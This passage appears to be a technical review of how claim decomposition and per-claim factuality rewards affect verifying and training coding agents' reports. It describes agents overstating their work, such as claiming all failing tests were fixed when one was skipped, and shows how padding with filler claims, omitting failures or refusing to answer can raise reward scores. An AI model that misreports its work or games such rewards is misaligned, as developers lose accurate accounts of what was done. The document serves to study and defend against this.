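- **Omission.** A key detail disappears, or a link such as a cause or a contrast.
- **Ambiguity.** A claim contains a pronoun or a phrase such as "this event" with nothing to identify it.
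- **Over-decomposition.** The decomposer repeats information or breaks simple facts into fragments.
- **Altered meaning.** A claim adds to the original text or contradicts it.

Hu and colleagues then used GPT-4o to look for these errors in the splits. The FActScore prompt produced far more over-decomposition than the VeriScore prompt, which tended to omit context. When they revised the FActScore splits to fix the errors found, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% it reached when checking whole answers. So bad splits caused much of the loss, although removing repeated claims also shortens the list, which leaves fewer chances for a false alarm.

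Splitting errors sometimes have smaller effects. In *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, researchers read 120 randomly chosen splits and found problems in 11. Five changed the meaning slightly, three left a segment partly unsplit, two left a reference unresolved and one contained an uninformative claim. Correcting a faulty split changed its score by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120 splits.

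The evidence a verifier receives with each claim can matter as much as the claim's wording. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting claims helped only when each smaller claim came with its own matching evidence. When every smaller claim came with the same evidence as the original, splitting brought no improvement on two datasets and could lower accuracy.

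The finding in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* suggests that a checker shouldn't give the verifier the entire trajectory with each of 20 claims. To check "after the edit, the tests pass", the verifier needs the edit and the test runs that followed it. Such evidence is harder to find for a large claim. For example, a search for evidence about "Done" may return a successful push and 225 passing tests but miss the entry showing that the push went to the wrong branch. *MiniCheck* similarly notes that splitting claims may still be necessary to find the evidence, even where it doesn't help a verifier judge it.

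This may be why checking whole claims worked well when Liu and colleagues tested TriQua, their format of triples with qualifiers. For a stress test, they used CLEARFACTS, a set of short but complex claims. TriQua beat the other methods that split claims, but Liu and colleagues describe checking each claim whole as a strong baseline. Because the claims were short and came with evidence, splitting them may have added little beyond showing which part was wrong.

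### Fitting the claim size to the verifier

Verifiers also differ in the claim size that suits them. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, merged human-written facts from biographies into claims of two, four, eight and 16 facts. For each size, they measured each verifier's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident on single facts, and a version of T5-3B trained for fact-checking was most confident on claims of four facts.

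Lu and colleagues then trained a small network to decide repeatedly whether to split a claim in two. They rewarded it for the resulting rise in the verifier's confidence, which requires no human labels. They report an average gain in accuracy of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this holds only for claims of two or four facts written by PerplexityAI. On ChatGPT's four-fact claims, the network was less accurate than all four existing prompts it was compared with, whichever of three methods the verifier used. With retrieved evidence, the network scored 0.652, while the prompts scored between 0.809 and 0.887. The verifier's confidence still rose on these claims, even though its accuracy did not.

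The competing scores may not reflect good judgment either. Six of the twelve on ChatGPT's four-fact claims are exactly 0.835, which probably means the verifier rejected every claim and 83.5% of them were false. Lu and colleagues accepted a claim only if the verifier accepted every piece, and under that rule a weak verifier can reject every claim.

Magomere and colleagues later compared this policy with their own trained decomposer and two of the standard prompts. The table gives averages over six test settings, which range from single sentences to long answers.

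| Decomposer | Claims per text | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy of Lu and colleagues | 1.7 | 64.7% |
| Trained decomposer of Magomere and colleagues | 8.1 | 71.4% |
| VeriScore prompt | 8.3 | 69.6% |
| FActScore prompt | 22.9 | 64.3% |

The middle sizes did best, but the rows differ in verifier as well as in number of claims. Magomere and colleagues kept the original verifier, Llama 3 8B, for the learned policy and used MiniCheck-7B with their own decomposer.

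Verifiers made both kinds of error in Magomere and colleagues' tests on Bing Chat's answers, which average 352 tokens. The learned policy left most of these answers nearly whole, at 1.7 claims each, and its verifier accepted 93.69% of the supported answers but rejected only 8.02% of the unsupported ones. Magomere and colleagues' own decomposer made about 31 claims per answer, and MiniCheck-7B then accepted 61.06% of the supported answers and rejected 50% of the unsupported ones. When they replaced MiniCheck-7B with ClearCheck-8B, it rejected too many answers, which they attribute partly to the large number of claims. Balanced accuracy was 50.9%, 55.5% and 51.5% respectively, so none of these systems was much better than guessing on long answers.

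A decomposer trained only to make the verifier accurate learned to write coarser claims. On sentences from PerplexityAI, which resembled the training data, the average number of claims fell from 2.0 to 1.5 and F1 rose from 67.5% to 72.7%. On the ChatGPT answers, the average fell from 5.1 to 3.4 and F1 dropped from 68.6% to 64.9%. Adding worked examples and a reward for well-formed claims gave an F1 of 73.2% on PerplexityAI and 67.2% on ChatGPT. So the claim size a decomposer learns from one verifier and one kind of text may be wrong for another kind of text, such as agents' reports.

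Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) note in *DECOMPOSERL* that methods which split claims have usually been less accurate than models that judge a claim whole. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to ask questions about a claim, answer them from the evidence and then give a verdict. One of the training rewards tests whether each question is necessary. A judge model removes the question and tries to reach the verdict from the remaining answers. The question gets full credit if a right verdict becomes wrong without it, half credit if a right verdict stays right, and a penalty if a wrong verdict becomes right.

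The model's balanced accuracy was 86.3% on benchmarks similar to its training data and 69.8% on others. It matched GPT-4.1-mini and models about four times its size. But Roy Dipta and colleagues had removed training claims that MiniCheck-7B already judged with high confidence, because such claims often need no splitting. Their model also reads all its answers before it decides, so one wrong answer doesn't necessarily decide the verdict, as it would under an all-or-nothing rule. The result shows that a small model can learn to split difficult claims usefully, which is compatible with the losses Hu and colleagues found on easy ones.

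### A detector tested on agents' reports

Of these experiments, only Yang and colleagues' used agents' reports. They compared FaithDetector with a baseline that used the same model and could read and search the same trajectories, but was asked only "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims that it flagged (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
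| Alarms that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Faithful claims that it cleared | 97.76% | 95.83% |

Of an estimated 480 or so unfaithful claims, FaithDetector missed around 60 and the baseline around 195. FaithDetector also raised about half as many false alarms, so in this case closer checking reduced both kinds of error. In one report, an agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning that more entries load as the user scrolls. The code loaded them only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the difference, but the baseline found nothing clearly wrong in the summary.

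Both systems chose their own claims, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting. Unlike the baseline, FaithDetector had the taxonomy and had to give evidence and reasons for each judgment, and either difference could have produced the gain. Still, the baseline's low recall shows that a strong model can miss about two in five false claims when it reads a report with only a general instruction.

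Requiring separate proof of everything can cause false alarms, as it did in one case with FaithDetector. An agent reported that `npm install`, which installs JavaScript packages, had generated package-lock.json, a file that records the exact version of each package. The log showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command then succeeded in the same directory. The annotators and the baseline accepted the claim because the command normally creates this file. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not checked afterwards that the file existed.

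Splitting claims finely makes this error more likely. A successful `npm install` is good evidence for the claim "`npm install` generated package-lock.json". If a decomposer extracts "package-lock.json exists" as a separate claim, that claim seems to need its own log entry, and an agent could satisfy the verifier only by listing the directory after every command. A better rule is to count a successful command as evidence of its ordinary side effects unless something else in the log contradicts them.

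That rule should cover only effects that normally follow when the command succeeds. In another session, an agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting, and kept only the lines of output that contained "Checked". The remaining line showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean". But Biome can print that line even when it finds problems, so the agent needed the full output to support its claim. A later check found a formatting error.

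## How claim size changes the reward

Claim size would affect training even if the verifier never made a mistake, because it determines how many verdicts go into a per-claim reward. If a report contains one false statement, every extra true claim reduces the penalty for that statement.

### The example report at four sizes

In the example run, the agent wrote "I fixed the failing tests and updated the docs". It had fixed three of the four tests, marked the fourth as skipped and updated README.md. The factual precision of the sentence depends on how the decomposer splits it:

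- As one claim, the sentence is contradicted, and precision is 0.
- As two events, the repair is contradicted and the update is supported, and precision is 0.5.
- As five claims, one for each test and one for the docs, four are supported, and precision is 0.8.
- As ten small claims, nine are supported, and precision is 0.9.

The ten small claims could be these, of which only number 7 is false:

1. The project has tests.
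2. Some tests were failing.
3. The agent worked on a failing test.
4. The agent fixed the first failing test.
5. The agent fixed the second failing test.
6. The agent fixed the third failing test.
7. The agent fixed the fourth failing test.
8. The project has docs.
9. The agent updated the docs.
10. The agent edited a file.

Suppose the agent had written an honest report: "Three of the four failing tests now pass, I marked the fourth as skipped, and I updated the README." Every part of it is true, so its precision is 1.0 at any claim size. That is higher than the flawed report's precision by 1.0 with one claim, 0.5 with two, 0.2 with five and 0.1 with ten.

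Other rewards can easily outweigh a small advantage for the honest report. Developers often add several rewards together, and one may come from a model that rates how satisfying a response is. If that model gave the cheerful flawed report 0.15 more than the honest one, the honest report would still earn the higher total with one, two or five claims, but not with ten.

Some training algorithms partly correct for small differences. GRPO, which most of the experiments below use, samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the group:

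$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

When GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.9 and 1.0 in a group of two reports become −1 and +1, the same as rewards of 0 and 1 would. So if honesty were the only difference between the reports, claim size would not matter. But the division also enlarges noise. A single false alarm against the honest report cancels its advantage, and false alarms become more likely with more claims. Some variants of GRPO only subtract the mean, which leaves a difference of 0.1 unchanged.

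Most methods also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, write the objective as the reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the original model. The best policy under that objective changes the odds of two reports according to the difference in their rewards:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{honest})}{\pi^*(\text{flawed})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{honest})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{flawed})}\; e^{(r_{\text{honest}} - r_{\text{flawed}})/\beta}$$

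With an illustrative $\beta$ of 0.1, an advantage of 1.0 multiplies the odds of the honest report by about 22,000, and an advantage of 0.1 multiplies them by 2.7. With the smaller advantage, a model that used to write the flawed report ten times as often as the honest one would still write it almost four times as often. Real training stops well short of this optimum, so the figures show only the direction of the effect.

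### Other ways to turn verdicts into a reward

Factual precision is one of several reward formulas in use. A designer could add 1 for every supported claim and subtract 1 for every contradicted one, or give 1 to a report with no false claims and 0 to any other. A fourth formula divides the number of supported claims $S$ by $T + 1$, where $T$ is the total number of claims. The table gives the flawed report's reward and then the honest report's, assuming that the decomposer splits both into the same number of claims.

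| Reward | One claim | Two events | Five claims | Ten claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision, $S/T$ | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.8 and 1 | 0.9 and 1 |
| Sum of +1 and −1 | −1 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 3 and 5 | 8 and 10 |
| All or nothing | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| $S/(1+T)$ | 0 and 0.50 | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.67 and 0.83 | 0.82 and 0.91 |

Under the sum, the honest report always leads by 2 when both reports yield equally many claims, which seems better than precision. But an agent that lies once can make up the loss with two extra true claims. If a concise honest report yields seven claims and the flawed one yields ten, one of them false, the flawed report wins by 8 to 7.

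The all-or-nothing reward does not change with claim size, as long as one of the pieces still contains the false part. But a single error or false alarm takes away the whole reward.

The formula $S/(1+T)$ comes from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, who added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a response contains no claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, point out a side effect. If $P$ is the precision, the formula can be rewritten as

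$$\frac{S}{1+T} = P \cdot \frac{T}{1+T}$$

so at any fixed precision above zero the reward rises with the number of claims. The honest report earns 0.50 as one claim and 0.91 as ten, although its content is the same. The flawed report with ten claims (0.82) also beats the honest report with two (0.67).

The side effect is small for long texts and larger for short ones. The factor $T/(1+T)$ is 0.97 for a biography with 30 claims, 0.86 for an agent's report with six claims (the average in Yang and colleagues' data), and 0.67 for a report with two. A formula that does little harm on biographies could therefore favour padding in agents' reports.

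### When an extra claim pays

During training the decomposer usually stays the same, so the agent cannot choose how finely a program splits its sentences. But it can choose what to write. Suppose an agent is considering one more claim, which has a probability $p$ of being true. Some algebra gives the value of $p$ above which the extra claim raises the expected reward:

| Reward | The extra claim pays if $p$ is above | Report with 2 of 2 claims true | Report with 1 of 2 claims true |
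|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | $S/T$ | Never pays | 0.50 |
| Sum of +1 and −1 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All or nothing | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| $S/(1+T)$ | $S/(1+T)$ | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Under both precision and $S/(1+T)$, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being true exceeds the report's current score. An agent whose report is half wrong therefore gains by adding claims it considers only 60% likely to be true. An agent whose report is fully accurate can't gain by adding claims under precision, but it can under $S/(1+T)$.

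The safest extra claims are almost certain to be true, such as "I looked at the project's structure" or "I read the test file". These filler claims raise the score but tell the reader nothing useful. If the flawed report yields two event claims and the agent adds eight filler claims, its precision rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Splitting the original sentence into ten pieces has the same result, but here a better decomposer would not fix the problem because the agent added the claims itself.

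Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* how easily filler raises precision in biographies. They asked ChatGPT for something tautological and obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami, repeated several times in different words. The answer said he was a professional football player, was part of a squad and played in a league, and it scored 81.5% for factual precision.

Padding can also raise scores that do not come from counting claims. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) appended random sentences from the source document to summaries that contained errors. Scores rose on most of the six metrics they tested, often by as much as when a person corrected the errors. GPT-4o-mini, asked to rate the summary as a whole, was among the exceptions. The summaries covered material such as news and dialogues, so the result applies to agents'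 reports only by analogy.

### Filler in trained models

The training experiments in this section used prompts that ask for facts, such as general questions and requests for biographies. None trained a model on agents' reports, and Yang and colleagues note that claim-level feedback for coding agents is still unproven. So the evidence that agents would pad their reports under such rewards is indirect.

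Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO. Their full reward was

$$\frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu \cdot \text{relevance}$$

The logarithm rewards detail. The relevance term is 1 if a language model prefers the response to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. It was added after early experiments in which a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney, stating that it had no details, and then giving many correct facts about immigration law.

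They then trained models with different parts of the reward switched on. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The last column is the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| $S/(1+T)$ only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
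| With detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| With relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| With more detail and relevance ($\lambda = \mu = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

GPT-4o least preferred the answers from the model with the best precision and the second-highest number of true claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that these answers included more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. The relevance term fixed this but lowered precision by 1.6 points compared with $S/(1+T)$ alone. Putting more weight on detail brought the problem back. Both the claim counts and the preferences come from language models, as there were no human judges.

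Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this method, which they call FactGRPO, and four others (FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH). The published results were not comparable because each paper used its own base model, training data, judge and metric. They first rebuilt each method in its original setting, but could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. Then they trained all five on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on biographies, general instructions that ask for facts, and two sets of short questions.

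None of the methods was significantly better than the untrained model on this common benchmark, with two weak exceptions. FAITH had higher precision on biographies when off-topic claims were excluded, but its biographies were a single sentence with an average of 0.4 supported claims. FactGRPO gained 0.017 on VeriScore's combination of precision and recall, also with off-topic claims excluded, but this gain was no longer significant when the expected number of correct claims changed from 20 to 23.

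Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favour format, length or brevity over factuality and relevance. FactGRPO's released settings turn the detail term off and weight relevance at 0.1, so a response can lose at most 0.1 for ignoring the question. One model, asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. The factual part of its reward was 0.93. Only a response with at least 13 claims can score that high, because a response with $T$ claims, all correct, earns $T/(1+T)$. A correct and relevant biography with five claims would earn about the same reward, 0.83 for factuality plus 0.1 for relevance.

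That model was mistakenly trained without the relevance term. When Amatya and colleagues trained again with the term included, the reward still rose with the number of filler claims in a biography.

Of the biographies that FactGRPO wrote, 36% contained true but irrelevant claims. This is weaker evidence against the formula than it seems, because the share was between 36% and 46% for every trained method that answered at length. Removing irrelevant claims also lowered FactGRPO's precision on biographies by only 4 points, compared with 7 for the untrained model. On the general instructions, however, it lowered FactGRPO's precision by 15 points and the untrained model's by 13.

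Amatya and colleagues also ran only 400 training steps, 11% of the published number, and trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. The number of claims per biography fell from 27.6 to 25.4, although the formula rewards making more claims. Their experiment therefore shows that the formula rewards filler, but not that training on it increased filler. The fall in preferred answers that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues measured after full training is better evidence that such training increases filler.

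The filler counts are probably too high. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, they confirmed the automatic judge's label for 99% of the claims it had called relevant but only 55% of those it had called irrelevant.

### Removing duplicates and trivia

Jiang and colleagues' remedy, Core, is a filter between the decomposer and the verifier. It selects a subset of the claims, and only the selected claims count towards precision. Three rules govern the selection:

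- No selected claim may follow logically from another selected claim, which removes duplicates and the weaker versions of a claim.
- A minimum share of the selected claims must follow from the text that they came from.
- Among the subsets that meet both conditions, Core takes the one with the highest total weight.

The weight measures how surprising a claim is. Jiang and colleagues first write down statements that are true of almost anything in the domain, such as "the person exists" or "the person breathes" for biographies. A claim $c$ then receives the weight

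$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid \text{trivial statements})$$

A claim that is nearly certain given the trivial statements has a weight close to zero, and Core can drop it altogether.

The weights also determine claim size. Suppose that a decomposer produces a large claim $c_1$ and its two halves, $c_2$ and $c_3$. The halves follow from the large claim, so Core cannot keep both levels. It keeps the large claim only if

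$$P(c_1) < P(c_2) \cdot P(c_3)$$

with each probability conditional on the trivial statements. This happens when each half makes the other less likely. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a coin. Someone who writes that it lands heads and that it lands tails is certain to be right once, which would give a precision of 50%. Core keeps the impossible joint claim instead, and the score is 0.

Applying the filter by hand to the ten small claims in the example would remove claims 1, 2, 3, 8 and 10, which all follow from other claims. Precision on the remaining five would be 0.8, down from 0.9. It would probably not fall further even if the decomposer also produced the claim that the agent fixed all four tests. An agent that fixes three tests has usually fixed the fourth, so the four separate claims support one another and Core would keep them instead of the combined claim. The filter would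 therefore remove the padding but keep the split into four test claims, which hides most of the damage.

The extra computation is modest, because small models can estimate which claims follow from others and how surprising each one is. The larger problem is that surprising claims are not always the important ones. "The tests pass" is one of the least surprising statements in an agent's report but one of the most important to the developer, while the exact length of a file the agent opened is surprising but useless. Core can also give no weight to sentences that a model judges irrelevant, which for agents' reports would mean irrelevant to the developer's request.

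### Equal weight for each event

Another remedy is to give every event in the report the same weight, however many claims the decomposer makes from it. This requires a rule for combining the claims within an event, and averaging them does not help much. In the five-claim version of the example, three of the four test claims are true and the docs claim is true, so the score is the mean of 0.75 and 1, or 0.88. In the ten-claim version, six of the seven test claims are true and all three docs claims are true, so the score is 0.93.

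If an event instead counts only when all its claims are supported, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of events with every claim supported}}{\text{number of events}}$$

and the flawed report earns 0.5 with two, five or ten claims. The honest report keeps its full advantage of 0.5. This reward treats each event as all or nothing, but an error in one event leaves the others alone, so the agent still receives credit for the docs.

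The rule has its own drawbacks. Splitting an event more finely than necessary now penalizes honest reports, because false alarms add up. Equal weights also give a one-line change to a document as much influence on the score as a database migration. And an agent can still raise its score by adding events. Writing "I read the configuration file" increases the flawed report's score from 1 in 2 to 2 in 3. To prevent this, the weights would have to go to the items in the developer's request instead of the events the agent chooses to mention.

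None of the training studies in this section used equal weight per event. The case for it rests on the arithmetic above.

### One verdict for the whole report

Chen, Asai and colleagues scored the whole response without splitting it into claims. Their reward, Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the response and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The verifier, a 32-billion-parameter model, processes the response and eight passages in one pass, which is two to four times as fast as extracting and checking separate claims. Adding a true but useless sentence does not increase the reward, because the response cannot score more than 1.

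Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward, Binary RAR, and compared it with training on VeriScore, which counts claims. In biographies, Binary RAR cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model removed about three-quarters of its false claims. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general instructions, the Binary RAR model's score barely changed, from 54.7 to 53.9. The VeriScore model's score fell to 42.2, which the researchers attribute to vague, high-level statements that were true but uninformative.

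Making a claim-based score binary did not have the same effect. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried giving a reward of 1 to any response whose VeriScore was at least 0.5, and answer quality still dropped. One weakness of such a threshold is that the result depends on claim size. The flawed report in the example fails as one claim but passes easily when split into ten.

Binary RAR's advantage over a claim-based reward did not appear in a later comparison. *Only Say What You Know* includes both as baselines and scores them with VeriScore on five sets of prompts.

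| Model | Untrained | Reward from VeriScore | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards score within a point of each other on every model, and on the two smallest Qwen models neither differs much from no training. The results do not directly contradict each other, because VeriScore's recall term penalizes short answers and the baselines may have used different training prompts from the original experiments. But they make it hard to say that a binary reward is reliably better.

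A single verdict on an agent's whole report would ignore claims that the log neither confirms nor refutes, since only contradictions count. An agent could then say without penalty that a server restarted when nobody had checked. The verdict would also depend on a verifier noticing a single false phrase in a long message, which Yang and colleagues' baseline often failed to do. Each miss could give a dishonest report full marks.

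Finally, a report that goes from three false claims to one still earns 0. When all the responses to a prompt receive the same reward, GRPO has nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### Reports that say less

A reward that punishes any false claim can also teach a model to make fewer claims. In the example, the agent could write only "I updated the docs". That report hides the skipped test but has perfect precision and gets 1 under the all-or-nothing reward. Only the sum and $S/(1+T)$ give the honest report a higher reward. Counted as two claims, it gets 2 and 0.67, while the evasive report gets 1 and 0.5. But these two formulas also reward adding filler to an accurate report, because counting claims cannot distinguish disclosures from padding.

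Chen, Asai and colleagues saw this problem in their experiments. When the penalty for moving away from the original model was weak ($\beta = 0.001$), the model earned its binary reward by giving very short answers with little information. Tripling the penalty prevented this. So a model trained with Binary RAR keeps giving detail partly because the original model already did. If an agent already leaves failures out of its reports, the same penalty would hold it to that habit.

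KnowRL, which trains on short questions, gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining to answer. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns an average of $3p - 1$, so declining earns more whenever $p$ is below two-thirds. In the reproduction by Amatya and colleagues, four training runs that departed from the published recipe ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of the questions. After a run that followed the recipe more closely, with a preliminary stage of supervised training, the model refused 0.2%.

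Refusals can also make a score look better. Amatya and colleagues tested the model that the KnowRL researchers released on 500 questions, using a metric that leaves out questions the model declines. Its accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but refusals rose from 10% to 93% of questions, and correct answers fell from nine to two.

FAITH produced short answers for a different reason. Its supervised training stage used brief question-and-answer pairs, which shortened the average biography from 274 words to three before reinforcement learning began. *Only Say What You Know* also tested methods that train models to abstain when unsure. These methods cut Qwen3-8B's VeriScore result from 65.6 to 30.2.

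These experiments concern questions about the world, where readers can at least see from a refusal that the answer is missing. When an agent's report omits the skipped test, the developer sees a short, accurate message and has no reason to look further.

### A checklist fixed before scoring

Padding and omission are both possible because the scored claims come from the report itself. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) take some of the scored claims from a checklist made before the model answers. To build it, they sample eight answers to each question from the original model, extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. They keep the supported claims and remove duplicates and unimportant ones.

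During training, a model marks each item on the list as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Two rewards follow:

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{\text{consistent}}{\text{consistent} + \text{contradicted} + \text{missing}} \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{consistent}}{\text{consistent} + \text{contradicted}}$$

Splitting the answer into smaller claims changes neither number, and filler adds no reward because it matches nothing on the list. An omission lowers recall, but a false claim about something not on the list does not lower either number. Li and colleagues therefore add a third reward, for truthfulness, which is the average score a small model gives to the answer's own claims.

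They tested combinations of these rewards on Qwen2.5-14B. The precision and recall columns are for LongWiki, a benchmark of long answers, with recall measured against 32 expected claims. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on another benchmark, LongFact.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 43.5% | 66.1% | |
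| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Half checklist, half truthfulness | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

Training on truthfulness alone gave accurate answers that left out much of what the original model could have said. Training on the checklist alone did not make the answers more accurate. Training on both rewards raised precision by about 12 points and recall by two. Li and colleagues also found that combining the rewards gave a better balance than either alone on several other benchmarks, including biographies.

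The truthfulness reward is still an average over the answer's own claims, so claim size affects half of the total reward. Li and colleagues also tried a version that averages only over claims the checklist does not cover and gives full marks if there are none. Under that version, padding can raise the score only if the answer contains an invented claim. A single invented claim outside the checklist scores close to 0 alone, but adding nine true but trivial ones raises the average to close to 0.9.

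Preparing the checklists and the truthfulness model took 20 hours, but Li and colleagues can reuse both in later runs. Computing the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for a reward based on FActScore. The checklist contains only facts that the original model produced in one of its eight samples, which limits what the model can learn to mention.

For an agent's report, the list would have to come from the developer's request and the trajectory instead. In the example, it might have two items: the state of the four tests that were failing and the state of the docs. The flawed report contradicts the first item and matches the second, so its precision and recall are both 0.5 no matter how finely its sentences are split. A report that says only "I updated the docs" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.5, and the honest report scores 1 on both.

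Whoever writes the checklist still has to choose whether the four tests are one item or four. With four test items and one for the docs, the flawed report scores 0.8 again. But the checklist writer makes this choice before the report exists, so the agent cannot change it by writing more. A program could produce some items by listing the tests that failed at the start and their status at the end. For others, such as whether "the docs" means one file or several, someone would have to interpret the request for every training task.

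## Testing a splitting rule before and during training

A designer who rewards each claim separately has to settle the splitting rule before training starts, when mistakes in it are easiest to find. Three tests at that stage need only the decomposer, the verifier and some saved trajectories. Measurements during training can show whether the agent has started writing its reports to suit the rule.

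### Rewording the same report

The quickest test is to rewrite a report several times without changing what it states, joining its sentences in one version and dividing them in another. The claims and the score should stay nearly the same, because every version describes the same work.

Suppose an agent renamed settings.yml to config.yml, updated two of the three scripts that load the file, and reran the build, which passed. It reports that it updated all three scripts. The report could take any of these forms:

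- Joined: "I renamed settings.yml to config.yml, updated all three scripts that load it, and reran the build, which passed."
- Plain: "I renamed settings.yml to config.yml. I updated all three scripts that load it. I reran the build and it passed."
- Divided: "I renamed settings.yml. Its new name is config.yml. Three scripts load the file. I updated all three. I reran the build. It passed."

The table applies two rules to them by hand and gives the number of supported claims.

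| Version | One claim per sentence | One claim per event |
|---|---|---|
| Joined | 0 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Plain | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Divided | 5 of 6 | 2 of 3 |

Under the sentence rule, factual precision ranges from 0 to 0.83 for the same work and the same false statement. An agent trained on that reward could raise its score just by writing shorter sentences. The two rules agree on the plain version, so a designer who tested only that version would miss the problem.

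It helps to compare the lists of claims before comparing the scores. If the number of claims follows the number of sentences, the rule is splitting at punctuation, which makes it too coarse for long sentences and too fine for short ones. If the claims match but the verdicts differ, the problem is in the verifier. A language model may split the same text differently on different runs, so the designer should first run the unchanged report several times. Only differences larger than the variation between those runs count as failures.

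The test reports need to include both true and false statements, because a fully accurate report has a precision of 1 however a rule splits it. The rewriting also takes some care, because joining "I edited the parser" to "the tests pass" with "so" adds a causal claim, and replacing "all three scripts" with their names adds information.

A rule can pass this test and still be useless. For example, a rule that treats every report as a single claim passes the test because it gives 0 of 1 for all three versions.

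### Three reports of one trajectory

Yang and colleagues propose, but have not run, a test of whether the score rewards the right report. An evaluator keeps the record of the work fixed and scores an overstated report, a faithful one and an over-hedged one. All three should receive the same credit for the task itself but different reporting scores.

They include the over-hedged report because a reward for avoiding false claims encourages omission. In one of their cases, an agent reported adding tooltips in seven places in an interface, but at one of them, a chart button, it had added only supporting code. A faithful correction would list the places that did get a tooltip and flag the button. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the error, but the developer would no longer be told which tooltips were added.

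For the renamed file, the plain version above can serve as the overstated report. A faithful report would state that the agent updated two of the three scripts and that deploy.py still uses the old name. An over-hedged one might read: "I renamed settings.yml to config.yml. Some scripts may now use the new name, but that needs checking. The build might work." The table shows each report's factual precision under three rules, assuming that the finest rule splits the overstated report into ten claims and that the verifier accepts the vague statements because none of them is false.

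| Report | Whole report as one claim | One claim per event | Ten small claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated | 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Faithful | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Over-hedged | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The faithful report should come first. Yang and colleagues do not rank the other two, but there is good reason to put the over-hedged report second. Its reader wastes time rechecking a build that passed, while the reader of the overstated report may ship a broken script.

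Each wrong order suggests a different fault:

- If the overstated report scores almost as high as the faithful one, the rule is probably too fine. Either the false part has disappeared from the claims, or many true claims surround it.
- If the overstated report scores higher, the reward may be paying for the number of claims, or the verifier may be raising false alarms on the faithful report. A verifier can also confuse an admitted failure with a false claim, for example by rejecting "deploy.py still uses the old name" because the developer wanted it changed.
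- If the over-hedged report ties with the faithful one, as in every column of the table, the reward ignores omissions. No change in claim size will fix this.
- If the over-hedged report scores below the overstated one, the decomposer may be dropping the hedges. "Some scripts may now use the new name" then becomes a firm claim that the verifier can reject.
- If the task credit differs between the reports, the program that grades the work is also reading the message.

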